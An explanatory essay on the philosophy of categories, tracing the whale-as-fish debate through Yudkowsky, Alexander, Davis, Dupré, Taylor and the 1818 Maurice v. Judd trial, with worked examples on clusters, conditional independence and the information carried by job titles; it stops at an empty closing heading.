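# Whether categories should follow human purposes or the clusters found in the world

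## The dispute over whales and fish, and the ideas it rests on

A category is a grouping of things, such as fish, birds or planets, usually named with a word. Categories let people use what they have seen to infer what they have not. For example, someone who hears that a bird is in the attic expects it to have feathers and a beak. Writers on language and reasoning disagree about what should determine a category's boundaries. Some hold that people may draw them wherever best serves their purposes, so calling a whale a fish is not an error. Others hold that people use categories to make predictions, and that boundaries which ignore how features occur together in the world make those predictions worse.

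The stock example is whether a whale is a fish, which a Manhattan jury had to decide in 1818 for the purposes of New York State law. Najafi (2007), who interviewed the author of a book on the trial, explains that the case arose from a statute that made all fish oil subject to inspection and tax. Samuel Judd, a merchant with three barrels of spermaceti (a waxy substance from the heads of sperm whales), turned the inspector away, arguing that the latest scientific authorities did not count whales as fish.

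Judd and the inspector could have agreed on every feature of the animal. A whale lives in the sea and has fins and a streamlined body. It also breathes air, nurses its young and has tiny hairs, and its genes are closer to a cow's than to a herring's. A person can know all of this and still ask whether the word "fish" covers whales. Some of these facts make whales resemble herring and others make them resemble cows, and any further fact would only add a resemblance to one side or the other. Scott Alexander (2014), in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories*, concluded that there is a fact about whether a whale has hairs but none about whether it is a fish.

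His opponents accept the same facts but reject the conclusion. They think a grouping has a purpose, and that it can serve that purpose badly even when everyone agrees on the facts about its members.

### What a category does

A word's extension is the set of things it applies to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose essays on reasoning led to the online forum LessWrong, explains the term with tigers in *Extensions and Intensions* (2008). The extension of his concept "tiger" is everything he calls a tiger. Its intension is the pattern in his brain that sorts what he sees into tigers and everything else. Neither a spoken definition nor pointing at an example fully conveys either one. Someone who hears "dangerous yellow-black striped animal" may picture a giant hornet, and someone who sees a person point at a tiger may think the word means "yellow thing". The dispute over whales is about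 whether they belong in the extension of "fish".

People use an animal's category to infer its other traits, and grouping dolphins with either water-dwelling animals or mammals leads to some correct predictions and some wrong ones. In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, Zack Davis (2019) considers someone who has never seen a dolphin and learns only that dolphins belong with the water-dwelling animals. This person will correctly predict fins and a streamlined shape, but may well wrongly predict that dolphins lay eggs, since 97% of known fish species do. If the same person had learned only that dolphins are mammals, they would have guessed correctly about birth and milk but wrongly about legs.

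*The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes groupings easier to compare by picturing each thing as a point in a configuration space, or "Thingspace", with one dimension for each feature. A robin's position is given by its mass, roughly 0.07 kilograms, along with its volume, colour, top flying speed and every letter of its DNA. If one plots many robins by mass and volume alone, the points fall nearly on a straight line, because bigger robins are heavier. The line is hard to notice when one thinks of robins as small flapping creatures, but it lets anyone who knows a robin's volume closely estimate its mass.

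Across a wider range of animals, the points form clusters, which are dense regions with few points between them. Yudkowsky imagines a map of all the birds in the world. Robins, sparrows, canaries and pigeons form tight neighbouring clusters near the middle, eagles and falcons lie a little way off, and penguins, ostriches and chickens lie further out. A human, such as Abraham Lincoln, is very far from all of them. An observer who has seen only a creature's beak and feathers can place it among the birds, and can then guess that it has other features birds share.

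Explaining why a single word can stand in for so many features requires the idea of conditional independence as well as clusters. Two features are conditionally independent if someone who already knows the category learns nothing more about one from the other. *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (Davis, 2021) gives the example of a dolphin's blowhole and flippers. An observer who spots a blowhole becomes more confident that the animal is a dolphin, and therefore that it has flippers. But if the observer already knows that the animal is a dolphin, seeing the blowhole adds no information about its flippers.

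Some invented numbers show how this works. A ship's crew glimpses 100 dolphins and 100 sharks in bad light. The crew reports a blowhole on 80 of the dolphins and, by mistake, on 10 of the sharks. It reports flippers on 90 of the dolphins and on 20 of the sharks. Suppose that within each species the two kinds of report have nothing to do with each other, so that both features turn up together on 72 dolphins and 2 sharks. Then:

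- Over all 200 animals, the crew reports flippers on 110, or 55%.
- Among the 90 animals with a reported blowhole, it reports flippers on 74, or 82%.
- Among dolphins with a reported blowhole the figure is 72 out of 80, or 90%, and among dolphins without one it is 18 out of 20, which is also 90%.

Once we know that an animal is a dolphin, learning that it has a blowhole doesn't change the probability that it has flippers. In symbols, P(flippers | dolphin, blowhole) = P(flippers | dolphin). Davis traces this to a common cause. Dolphin DNA produces both features, and if nothing else connects them, one is evidence of the other only because each is evidence of the DNA.

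Conditional independence lets a mind use categories to track fewer relations. Twenty features form 190 pairs, but a mind that tracks only how each feature relates to the category has 20 relations to track, and it loses nothing when the features are conditionally independent given the category. Alexander describes the same simplification for planets. He contrasts a network that links size, roundness and orbit directly to one another with a network that links each of them to a central node, "planet", and he thinks people use something like the second. So the two sides agree about how categories work, at least in the ordinary case where the features go together.

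### Why Yudkowsky thought a definition could be wrong

Yudkowsky argues that birds already formed a cluster in configuration space before anyone had a word for them, and that people created the category by observing that cluster. On his account, people use a word to point to a cluster and a definition to help others find it. "Feathered flying things" is a good enough definition of birds, although penguins do not fly, and he regards the objection about penguins as nitpicking. He does not expect a natural cluster to have any feature that all its members share and all outsiders lack. Humans have ten fingers, for example, but nobody concludes that a man with nine is not human.

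A definition can have exceptions, but in Yudkowsky's view it fails if it picks out no cluster at all. His *Where to Draw the Boundary?* (2008) illustrates this with an invented word, "electromugnetism", for a group that includes lightning, compasses and Franz Mesmer's "animal magnetism" (now known as hypnosis) but leaves out light. Anyone who tries to discover how electromugnetism works will struggle, because hypnosis has no cause in common with lightning, and the group excludes light, which does belong with electricity and magnetism.

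The later dispute took up an example from the same essay. Someone offers the list {salmon, guppies, sharks, dolphins, trout} as the meaning of "fish", and adds that a list cannot be wrong, since set theory guarantees that the set exists. Yudkowsky answers that the list was a guess. People collect things that feel similar and then guess at why they are similar. When they find out what the things really have in common, both the explanation and the list may turn out to be mistaken. He compares this to fitting a curve through data, where one can dispute the equation or argue that some of the points came from a different source and should never have been on the graph. He writes that the defender of the list should "stop playing nitwit games" and take the dolphins off it.

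*Extensions and Intensions* adds a psychological reason for doubting that people can define words as they please. The brain keeps sorting things by a learned test, mostly without conscious direction, and announcing a new definition does not change the test. A man may define Mars as the god of war, but his mind still attaches the name to a particular red light in the night sky. His definition then amounts to a belief about the light, and the belief may be false. Yudkowsky suspects that this is why people argue "by definition", since nobody would gain anything by changing a definition if the change affected nothing else.

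How good is the argument? For electromugnetism it seems to me hard to resist, because hypnosis shares little with lightning beyond a name.

The dolphin example is weaker, because dolphins share a body shape, fins and a habitat with salmon and sharks, and Yudkowsky does not say in the essay which discovery showed that those similarities were the wrong ones to classify by. Davis, who defends the conclusion, conceded in a comment under his *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* (2021) that the original dismissal was "sloppy and flawed".

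Clusters alone do not settle the dispute either. Yudkowsky's map of birds measures distance by how similar the birds seem to people, and another measure could put different animals close together. Readers raised this problem in the comments under *Where to Draw the Boundary?*. One wanted a word for red flowers because liking them mattered more to that reader than their taxonomy. Another remarked that nobody can judge how useful a definition is without saying what it is meant to be useful for.

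### How the exchange unfolded

Yudkowsky posted his essays on clusters and boundaries on 8 and 21 February 2008. Alexander, a psychiatrist, published his essay on the blog Slate Star Codex in November 2014. Davis, a programmer and blogger, first answered him openly in 2018 with *The Categories Were Made for Man to Make Predictions*. In April 2019 he published *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, which borrows Alexander's phrases without naming him. That December, Alexander added a note to his essay clarifying that he had not meant people can define words however they like and forget about it. In most cases, he wrote, the territory suggests only a few plausible definitions, with growing penalties for straying from them. In June 2021 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote on Twitter that it took "staggering" definitional gymnastics to believe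 that dolphins aren't fish. Davis replied within days. Soares answered that he had written the thread in a joking spirit and largely agreed with the counterpoints, though he still thought there should be a word for the swimming creatures. Davis gave his fullest account of the biology that September in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*.

Alexander's essay applied the argument about whales to transgender people. He held that the categories "man" and "woman" may follow a person's self-identification, and that relieving severe distress is a good reason to use them that way. Davis explains in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context for My Philosophy of Language Agenda* that he wrote in response to that application. Soares said that gender had not crossed his mind.

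### Where the sides part

The two sides disagree less about whales than the tone of their exchange suggests. Alexander grants that the world limits which definitions are sensible, and Davis grants that ancient sailors had a legitimate use for a word that covered both sharks and dolphins. They still differ over which similarities should count. A dolphin resembles a salmon in shape and habitat, but it resembles a horse in its blood, its bones and the way its young are born and fed. Someone has to decide which of these similarities the word "fish" should follow, or whether English needs a word for each.

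It is also unclear how much freedom a purpose gives people in choosing their categories. A harbour master and a zoologist want to predict different things about whales. Perhaps each is therefore free to decide whether whales count as fish. Or perhaps their purposes determine only what they want to predict, and the facts about the animals determine which categories predict it well.

Some reasons for drawing a category's boundary in a particular place have nothing to do with prediction. Judd had one in 1818, since his barrels escaped the tax if whales were not fish. Another is the wish to spare a person distress. Alexander and Davis disagree most about whether any reason of this kind may change a category's boundary.

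## The case that people may draw categories to suit their purposes

Alexander opens *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* by defending the ancient Hebrews for calling a whale a fish. Some atheists take the big fish that swallows Jonah to be a whale and conclude that the Bible contains an error, since whales are not fish. Alexander thinks this argument is silly. One could answer that the Hebrews had never heard of genetics, but he makes the stronger claim that they could have sequenced the genome of every animal in the sea and still called a whale a fish without making a mistake.

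### King Solomon's word for sea creatures

He argues through a story about a time traveller who tries to tell King Solomon that whales are mammals. The translator is poor, so the traveller explains the English words with examples. Fish are things like herring, bass and salmon, and mammals are things like cows, sheep and pigs. Solomon says the Hebrew words are *dag* and *behemah*. When the traveller says that a whale is a *behemah*, Solomon laughs and replies that a *dag* is a finned creature that swims in the sea, and a *behemah* is a legged creature that walks on the earth. The traveller insists that genes determine what is a *dag*, and Solomon answers that the traveller did not know the word ten minutes ago.

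The examples caused the confusion, because herring, bass and salmon all live in water and all belong to the same part of the evolutionary tree. Nobody can work out from them whether *dag* is defined by habitat or by descent. The difference between the two words shows only with an animal like the whale, which lives in water but belongs to a different part of the tree.

Solomon also has a practical reason for his usage. He has to decide which ministry will run his kingdom's blubber and whale oil business. The Ministry of Dag is on the coast and employs sailors, while the Ministry of Behemah is strong inland and employs mounted hunters. If Solomon sorted animals by descent, whales would go to the Ministry of Behemah, whose staff hunt on horseback. Alexander imagines him studying evolution for ten years, accepting all of it, and replying that biologists do need a word for closely related animals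 but should make up their own.

Alexander retells the story with an American to show that it doesn't depend on Solomon speaking another language. In this version, a bearded television star pronounces the word "feesh" and applies it to anything that swims in the ocean. Like Solomon, he becomes a world expert on evolution and keeps using the word the same way. The traveller can point out that distinguished professors use "fish" differently, but Alexander regards this as an appeal to status, since it amounts to telling the man to talk like more important people.

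According to Alexander, most fish have gills and fins and lay eggs, and most mammals have lungs and legs and bear live young, so for most animals nobody has to choose which trait matters. Whales, lungfish and platypuses have some traits from each list. Biologists settled such cases by descent, so they don't count whales as fish. Astronomers similarly settled Pluto's status at a meeting. Alexander thinks the biologists' convention is worth keeping because it lets everyone use the words the same way, but he also calls it "kind of arbitrary" and attributes it to how much biologists care about descent.

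The story shows that two peoples can know the same facts and sort whales differently without either being confused, but it does not quite show that there is no fact about whether a whale is a fish. Solomon laughs because the traveller has said something false in Hebrew, as anyone who has learned the word *dag* knows that it includes whales. Once a community has settled how it uses a word, members and visitors can apply it wrongly. Alexander's claim holds for the choice between uses, before anyone has settled it.

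### Borders that are foolish but not false

Alexander compares drawing a category's boundary to drawing a national border. He asks the reader to imagine heading a United Nations committee that must divide Israel from Palestine, after both sides have sworn to accept the result. The committee has some strong candidates, such as the line before the 1967 war, and trade-offs to weigh, but no correct line to discover. For example, a strip of land joining Gaza to the West Bank would make Palestine contiguous but cut the city of Eilat off from the rest of Israel.

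The committee could also draw absurd borders, such as confining Palestine to a circle five miles in radius around the Israeli city of Rishon LeZion. Alexander calls such borders dumb but not false. They would serve almost no goal that a person settling the conflict could have. But a despot who wanted both peoples to stop bothering him might have good reason to cut the territory in half with a straight line.

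National borders have oddities that make sense only when you know what people wanted from them. When Alexander wrote, Turkey held a few square metres around an ancestral tomb some twenty miles inside Syria, and stationed special forces there. Namibia has a panhandle about three hundred miles long because its German colonisers wanted to reach the Indian Ocean by the Zambezi river. The border they drew was useless for this because it met the river just upstream of Victoria Falls, which boats cannot pass, but no one would call it untrue.

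Alexander says a category "fish" that contained herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid, but only because it would fail every conceivable goal of whoever designed it. He takes this from David Hume, who, as Alexander reads him, held that we can call a thing bad only as a means to some end.

That concession is larger than it looks, because whether horsemen can catch whales is a matter of fact. On Alexander's own terms, Solomon could learn from the facts that he had drawn a category badly. If a person's goal is to predict what animals will do, a "stupid" category is nearly the same as a "wrong" one, so the remaining disagreement between Alexander and his critics is about other kinds of goals. The comparison between categories and borders also has a weak point. Borders depend on agreement, so a treaty can make a village part of Turkey, but whales lack gills whatever people agree. Davis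 attacks this weakness in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, arguing that a useful category must reflect structure that exists regardless of what anyone values.

In a December 2019 note, Alexander warns of penalties for straying from the few definitions that the territory suggests. He also lists confusion, muddled communication and openings for deceptive rhetoric as possible drawbacks of a definition.

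In practice, the note rules out most of what "any way you want" had seemed to permit. But he does not withdraw the principle that a boundary cannot be factually incorrect, and penalties are a kind of criticism the essay already allowed. The note changes nothing for whales, since habitat and descent are both among the definitions that the territory suggests.

It also considers people whom the essay had left out. The essay judged a category by the goals of the person who designed it, so a man who redefines a word to mislead his customers has drawn a good category if they believe him. Muddled communication and deceptive rhetoric harm the listener, and counting these harms against a category means that the designer's goals are no longer the only ones that matter.

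### Everyday words and biologists' words

Alexander's argument resembles an earlier one in the philosophy of biology. In *Are Whales Fish?*, an essay first published in 1999, John Dupré argues that everyday language and science sort living things in largely independent ways. The two serve different ends, and an everyday kind may be as real as a biological one. For example, biologists have found no good reason to group together all the plants that cooks call onions, but there are presumably objective facts about those plants that make them good for flavouring stews.

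Dupré argues that "fish" is an everyday word that people mistake for a scientific one. Dictionaries define a fish as a cold-blooded vertebrate with gills, which sounds scientific but does not fit all the animals it is supposed to cover. Some tuna keep their bodies as much as 20 degrees warmer than the water around them, and one lungfish gets only 10 percent of its oxygen from water through its gills. Dupré doubts that anyone would stop calling the lungfish's descendants fish if they lost their gills altogether. Similarly, English speakers generally don't count dolphins as whales because they are too small, although dolphins are more closely related to toothed whales than toothed whales are to baleen whales.

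He therefore thinks that parents mix two systems when they teach a child that whales cannot be fish because they are mammals. Nothing in zoology prevents an animal from being both a fish and a mammal. A child who learned that whales are "mammalian fish" would know that whales suckle their young, and might also learn that "fish" is a loose everyday term.

In this essay Dupré concludes that whales are not fish, reversing his position in an earlier paper. He takes it as decisive that educated speakers now almost unanimously refuse to call a whale a fish. In his view, whales used to be fish and stopped being fish when people changed the way they talked. He thinks people made the change for a bad reason, the belief that scientists had found out what fish are. He also considers a moral explanation for the change, since many people who would happily eat a tuna sandwich are outraged by the offer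 of a whale steak, but he rejects it because whales ceased to be fish long before anyone worried about eating them.

Dupré's position therefore differs from Alexander's. If usage decides, someone who calls a whale a fish in English today is wrong, even if they have a good purpose for doing so. A change that people made through a misunderstanding binds later speakers as firmly as one they made for good reasons. Dupré's argument strongly supports the claim that zoologists had no authority to correct the old sailors, but it gives hardly any support to the claim that an individual may redraw the category.

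### When a purpose counts against a category

Henry Taylor (2019), in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears*, takes up the worry that if interests justify categories, any category will do as long as somebody wants it. He starts with a school photographer, who groups children by height, and a school cook, who groups them by what they can eat. The cook may group together two children whom the photographer separates, and neither grouping is the correct one.

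Biologists also group the bears of Alaska's ABC islands differently depending on what they want to explain. These bears descend from female polar bears and male brown bears and can mate with both. A biologist who wants to know how the island bears came to have brown fur and polar-bear mitochondrial DNA will group all the bears that can exchange genes, which puts island bears, brown bears and polar bears in one species. Someone who wants to explain how bears adapted to life on the Arctic ice will leave the island bears out, because they live more like brown bears.

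Taylor then argues that people should reject a system of categories if it fails to serve the interest it was meant for, or if a rival serves that interest better. Astrologers, for example, count the Sun and Moon as planets to predict people's lives and personalities. The grouping doesn't help them predict either, so it fails by their own standard. Taylor's example of the second test is cancer, which doctors have traditionally classified by the organ where it starts. Some researchers now propose classifying cancers by molecular profile instead. If the new grouping is more useful for treatment, doctors should prefer it for treatment, even though the old one was of some use.

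By these tests, Taylor finds that biologists should drop the category "fish". Biologists who study how traits pass down the generations want groups called clades, which contain an ancestor and all of its descendants. Fish are not a clade, because the category leaves out four-limbed animals, including mammals, which descend from the same ancestor. Taylor considers several other uses for the category in biology and finds that it either fails or works less well than clades. He concludes that biologists take no position on whether whales are fish. They do not classify whales as fish, but this does not mean they classify them as non-fish, just as the absence of "beautiful painting" from science does not show that *The Last Supper* is ugly.

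He criticizes ordinary speakers just as strongly. He thinks people stopped calling whales fish because they wanted to agree with a scientific discovery, but that no such discovery exists, so the modern category fails at its own purpose. He also doesn't think whalers needed the older category. Whales move through the water and avoid threats somewhat as fish do, but a whaler hunts whales and has no use for a category that includes herring and mackerel.

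There is some historical evidence for his view of whalers. In Najafi and Burnett's *Cutting the World at Its Joints* (2007), the historian D. Graham Burnett describes the logbooks of American whalemen from the 1820s and 1830s, who usually kept the word "whale" for species they could sell. A man might record plenty of finbacks and sulphur-bottoms "but no whales". Sulphur-bottoms are blue whales, which he did not count because they were too big and too fast to kill. This is a clear case of a category drawn to suit a purpose, and it is much narrower than "fish". But Burnett also reports that most whalemen called whales fish, so they evidently found the broader word useful too.

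Taylor's case against the everyday category is weaker than his case against the biological one. He examines one motive for leaving whales out and one trade that included them, and says he has no room for others. Solomon's ministry would pass both of his tests. It has to send ships after both herring and whales, and habitat sorts animals for that job better than descent does. A cook planning a menu needs a category that includes salmon and sharks, and it doesn't matter to the cook that this category isn't a clade. The paper does establish that a view based on interests can provide evidence-based grounds for rejecting categories.

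### A jury decides what counts as fish oil

In *Maurice v. Judd*, a New York court heard this dispute on 30 and 31 December 1818. James Maurice, the inspector whom Samuel Judd had turned away, sued for his fees. Samuel Latham Mitchill, a leading naturalist, testified for Judd that a whale was "no more a fish than a man". Najafi and Burnett report that two whalemen also testified and disagreed with each other. A captain who was proud of reading the encyclopedia said that whales were obviously not fish, while the other man said that people in the industry had always called them fish. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña (2020), in *On Whales and Fish. Two models of interpretation*, describe what followed. Richard Riker told the jury to acquit Judd if they found either that whales were not fish or that whale oil was not fish oil. The jury found for Maurice in fifteen minutes. Legislators later exempted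 whale oil, but Judd still had to pay, because Riker reasoned that the change would have been unnecessary unless the old law had covered whale oil.

In "Fishy business" (2014), the philosopher Mark Sainsbury argued that there is trouble whether we say the jury was wrong or right to count whales as fish. If the jurors were wrong, a whole community was misusing its own word, although a community's use of a word is supposed to determine its meaning. If "fish" meant something different in 1818 and included whales, the jurors and modern readers are both right in their own senses of the word, and nobody disagrees. But the people in the courtroom thought they had a real disagreement, and modern readers think the jury gave the wrong verdict.

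Ian Phillips argues in *Cetacean semantics*, a reply from the same year, that the jury had to decide what the statute meant by "fish oil", not whether whales are fish. If the statute used the term as the oil trade did, Judd should have won, since one merchant thought whale oil and fish oil as different as molasses and sugar. If it followed common speech, the inspector should have won, because most people at the time called whales fish. Phillips compares the case to *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), in which the US Supreme Court held that tomatoes were vegetables for import duty. The justices knew that a tomato is botanically a fruit, but they thought the tariff followed the language of people who buy, sell and cook.

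Phillips also finds Alexander's position, more or less, in two Victorian philosophers. William Whewell thought it was wrong to call whales fish when discussing their anatomy but proper when discussing the whale fishery, and John Stuart Mill agreed that the answer depends on the purpose for which one is considering whales. Mill's support looks weaker in Najafi and Burnett's interview, where the historian says that Mill ultimately wanted scientific and ordinary usage to converge on the categories that would be chosen by someone who knew everything about the objects and had no particular interest in any of their characteristics.

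I think Phillips is right about the law, but he gives purposes a smaller role than Alexander does. "Fish" and "fish oil" already had several established uses, and the jurors could at most use the statute's purpose to choose among them, not to draw a boundary wherever it would do the most good.

Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña add that some words cannot have several equally correct uses. Doctors once pronounced people dead who were in temporary cardiac arrest or a cataleptic state, and families buried them. No one now says that those people were dead in the sense used at the time. Speakers had always meant the irreversible end of life, whatever that turned out to be, so the pronouncements were false even when everyone accepted them. By contrast, cooks and botanists use "fruit" differently, and neither use makes the other wrong.

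In their view, "fish" used to behave like "fruit" and now behaves more like "dead", which is why the verdict still looks wrong even to people who understand how New Yorkers talked in 1818. They attribute the change partly to moral feeling, whereas Dupré gave it no role. Many people now object to putting whales in a class of animals that it is normally acceptable to hunt and eat. They add that vegetarians could not remove salmon from the category in the same way, because doing so would severely distort the taxonomy.

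The example of "dead" is a problem for Alexander's claim, as stated, that a category boundary can never be factually incorrect. He could reply that speakers chose to use "dead" in this strict way and might have chosen otherwise. That seems true, but once they have made that choice, the facts determine who is dead, and a doctor who drew the boundary elsewhere out of kindness or convenience would still be burying a living person.

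### Coining a word and changing one

Alexander's essay conflates the freedom to coin a word for any grouping that interests us with the freedom to try to change what an existing word means to others. Coining a word burdens the rest of the community very little. If a ministry invents a term for everything it catches from ships, existing sentences keep their meaning. Davis grants the ancient sailors this freedom to coin words.

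Changing the meaning of an existing word, however, also changes the propositions expressed by sentences that already use it. *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* illustrates this with a made-up word, "Foo", which speakers use for one cluster of things until someone extends it to a second. Similarly, "No fish suckles its young" is true in present-day English, but it would become false if English speakers counted whales as fish again, even though no animal would have changed and nobody would have discovered anything. Anyone who relied on that sentence would have to be told about the change. When the sentence is a law, the change can be expensive, because the boundary of one word can decide who owes money, as it did in Judd's case.

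On this view, the story of Solomon supports less than Alexander concludes from it. Solomon objects that a stranger wants to change a word the Hebrews already use, and tells the stranger to coin a new one. English speakers today could give the same answer to anyone who wants to classify whales as fish again, as Soares wanted to in the 2021 thread that *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* quotes. They could also answer Alexander's proposal about transgender people the same way, since it concerns two of the most common words in the language.

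A defender of Alexander could fairly answer that existing usage can be changed. People stopped classing whales as fish through such a change, and doctors who regroup cancers by molecular profile will be changing the meaning of old words for a good reason. But these changes work only once many people adopt them. Alexander's border comparison also depends on agreement. He writes of "agreed-upon" borders, and both sides had sworn to accept the committee's line, so a committee member could not have moved the border by drawing a line on his own map.

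It is often easier to let a word have two senses. Davis points out in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context* that people sometimes count ice as water and sometimes don't, and that this rarely confuses anyone. If he asks for water and someone brings ice, he can explain that he meant the liquid, and the other person will say "Oh, okay". This works as long as listeners can tell which sense a speaker means, or can ask. Shoppers can tell which sense of "tomato" is meant, but readers of New York's oil statute could not tell with whale oil, so legislators had to write an exemption for it into the law.

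When a word's meaning changes without listeners knowing, the harm depends on what they infer from the word. If "fish" is changed to include whales, someone who expects a fish only to have fins and live in salt water will not be misled, but someone who expects gills and eggs will be wrong about some of the animals. Alexander's comparison of categories with borders gives no way to work out how often such errors would occur.

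## The case that categories must follow clusters in the world

Davis tries to measure how much a badly drawn category harms the people who use it. In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* he treats a category as a predictive model. Moving its boundary changes what a typical member is like, and therefore what people should expect of the next one. Facts can then count against a boundary much as they count against a weather forecast.

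Davis scores a category by the logarithm of the probability its user assigned to what they later observed. Suppose someone who knows only that dolphins live in water groups them with fish. About 97% of known fish species lay eggs, so this person expects a dolphin to lay eggs with 97% probability and to bear live young with 3%. When a dolphin gives birth to a live calf, the penalty is log₂(1/0.03), or about 5 bits. For someone who had grouped dolphins with monkeys and horses and given live birth 97%, the penalty would be only about 0.04 bits. Davis calls a category "wrong" to the extent that relying on it makes this score worse.

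Categories can be wrong in this way to different degrees, and people rarely propose very wrong ones. Davis remarks that nobody would coin a word for all the lumps of matter that match any of 29,122 long descriptions and have nothing else in common. A grouping that occurs to a person nearly always rests on some real similarity, so teachers struggle to find a natural example of a bad one. Davis interprets Yudkowsky's demand to take dolphins off the list of fish the same way. The list reflected a similarity between dolphins and salmon, but it missed the many respects in which dolphins are more like horses.

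### A dolphin can belong to two clusters

Davis argues that a category boundary has to capture some statistical structure in the world, but the world may contain several structures that cut across each other, so he does not think that each thing has one correct category. He grants that a scholar translating the ancient sailors' word for swimming creatures might reasonably write "fish", and that correcting the sailors would not necessarily have helped them.

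An animal can belong to two clusters at once. Suppose that four features describe each animal, and that a typical fish scores [1, 2, 2, 1], a typical mammal [8, 9, 9, 10], and a dolphin [1.1, 2.1, 9.1, 10.2]. The dolphin's first two scores are within 0.1 of the fish's and nearly 7 away from the mammal's. Its last two are within 0.2 of the mammal's and at least 7 away from the fish's. Observers who compare animals on the first two features will group dolphins with fish, those who use the last two will group them with mammals, and both will have described the dolphin correctly.

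Mathematicians call such a selection of features a subspace of the full configuration space. Davis admits that the full space is not well defined, because no one knows how to list every property a thing has, but he thinks people can get by with whichever properties interest them. He also lists other ways real cases are messier than his examples. The points may be spread so evenly that no gap separates the groups, as with heaps of sand of every size, or people may settle on a boundary that is easy to agree on even though another would fit the data slightly better.

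People's interests may decide which features they compare, but Davis thinks the data then determine the categories. He contrasts two maps that leave out mountains. A political map omits them because its users want to know about governments. The other is a geographic map from which someone has removed Mount Everest because his sister died climbing it. The political map is accurate about everything it covers, but anyone who relies on the geographic map will be wrong about the Himalayas.

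This concession resolves most of the disagreement over whales. Alexander holds that descent and habitat are both acceptable ways to define "fish", and Davis agrees that both pick out real clusters. But Davis still denies that the choice between them is arbitrary. He argues that if it were, people would be willing to settle it with a coin flip, and that whatever makes them refuse is their real reason, which others can examine. This is a good reply to someone who calls definitions arbitrary to avoid an argument, such as a man who arrives half an hour after a meeting starts and says that "late" is subjective. It is a weaker reply to Alexander, whose Solomon openly states a reason for his usage.

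### Merging two clusters

Davis's opponent can answer that someone who calls dolphins "fish" can still make accurate predictions about dolphins. To test this answer, Davis invents two groups of things, Foos and Quuxes, with three measurable features. The Foos cluster around [1, 2, 3], so a typical Foo scores 1 on the first feature, 2 on the second and 3 on the third. The Quuxes cluster around [2, 4, 6]. A speaker announces that "Foo" will now cover both groups and insists that this does no harm. If something scores 2 on the first feature, the speaker will call it a Foo and still predict 4 and 6 for the other two.

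According to Davis, a speaker who can do this is still sorting things into two groups. Someone who really used a single merged category, with equal numbers of both kinds in it, would predict the average member:

- For the second feature, (2 + 4) / 2 = 3.
- For the third feature, (3 + 6) / 2 = 4.5.

Seeing a 2 on the first feature would not help the speaker predict the others. Davis assumes that features are conditionally independent within a category, so the 2 could improve the other predictions only by showing which category the thing belongs to, and the speaker now has just one. The merged predictions also match neither Foos nor Quuxes, since they are off by about 1 and 1.5 for both. If Foos outnumbered Quuxes three to one, the averages would be 2.5 and 3.75, closer to the Foos and further from the Quuxes.

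The result depends on the assumption of conditional independence. Without it, a mind could use a single category for Davis's Foos and Quuxes, because a typical Quux scores exactly twice what a typical Foo does on every feature. The mind would only need to add a rule that the second feature is about twice the first and the third about three times the first. If the first feature were 2, it would predict 4 and 6 for the others. People seem to reason this way about robins, whose volume predicts their mass although they all belong to one category.

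Davis leaves room for such a rule. He says that the knowledge linking a first score of 2 with 4 and 6 has to be "represented somewhere" in the mind, but he does not insist that it take the form of a category. The example therefore shows that nobody can discard the distinction between Foos and Quuxes and keep the predictions that depended on it. A mind may store the distinction as two categories, as a rule within one, or without a name. Davis adds that once people have the knowledge, a word for the things near [2, 4, 6] may be worth having because it lets them share that knowledge easily.

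### What a job title tells an applicant

Davis's other worked example concerns listeners, who have only the word to go on. A man who sorts objects in a factory asks for a promotion, and his boss, Bob, makes him "Vice President of Sorting". His duties and his wage of $9.50 an hour stay the same. He still reports to Susan, whose title has changed from Senior Sorter to Senior Vice President of Sorting. The man complains that his new title led him to expect more money, more authority and new challenges. Bob replies that the promotion is real, since anyone can find the title on the employee roster, and offers to print business cards.

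To show what is wrong with Bob's reply, Davis describes every job by four features: the complexity of its tasks, its pay, its authority and the prestige of its title. Each is either high or low. At first, two thirds of jobs are low on all four features and one third are high on all four. Applicants can see only the title when they choose where to apply, but they can infer the pay from it because the two are always both high or both low.

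Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain someone is about a feature before learning it. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability of each possible value by log₂ of one over that probability and adds up the results. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. For pay, which is low in two thirds of jobs, the sum is:

H(pay) = ⅔ log₂(3/2) + ⅓ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits

Titles are low and high in the same proportions, so H(title) is also 0.918 bits. The joint entropy, H(pay, title), measures uncertainty about the two together. Only two combinations occur, low with low and high with high, so it too comes to 0.918 bits. The mutual information, which is how much the title tells an applicant about pay, is then:

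I(pay; title) = H(pay) + H(title) − H(pay, title) = 0.918 + 0.918 − 0.918 = 0.918 bits

An applicant who learns the title has no uncertainty left about pay.

Suppose that many companies copy Bob, and half of the low-paid jobs get high titles. A third of all jobs now have low pay and a low title, a third have low pay and a high title, and a third have high pay and a high title. Nobody's pay has changed, so H(pay) stays the same. Titles have gone from two thirds low to two thirds high, so their entropy also stays the same. But there are now three combinations of pay and title instead of two, and all three are equally common, so the joint entropy rises to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits.

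| Quantity, in bits | Before the new titles | After the new titles |
|---|---|---|
| H(pay) | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| H(title) | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| H(pay, title) | 0.918 | 1.585 |
| I(pay; title) | 0.918 | 0.252 |

The title has lost almost three quarters of its information about pay. A low title still guarantees low pay, but half of the jobs with high titles now pay badly, so an applicant who sees a high title can only guess at the pay. If the companies had promoted every remaining clerk in the same way, all jobs would have high titles and the mutual information would fall to zero.

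By the same calculation, if all companies swapped the two titles, so that every sorter became a vice president and every vice president a sorter, the title would again carry 0.918 bits once applicants had caught on. Alexander is right that it doesn't matter which sound people attach to which group. The information disappears when people use one title for jobs that differ in pay, authority and duties.

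Davis notes that an employee who still has the new title when applying elsewhere can benefit from employers who remember what the title used to mean. This benefit lasts only until employers adjust, and it harms people who relied on the old meaning.

### Thin and thick subspaces

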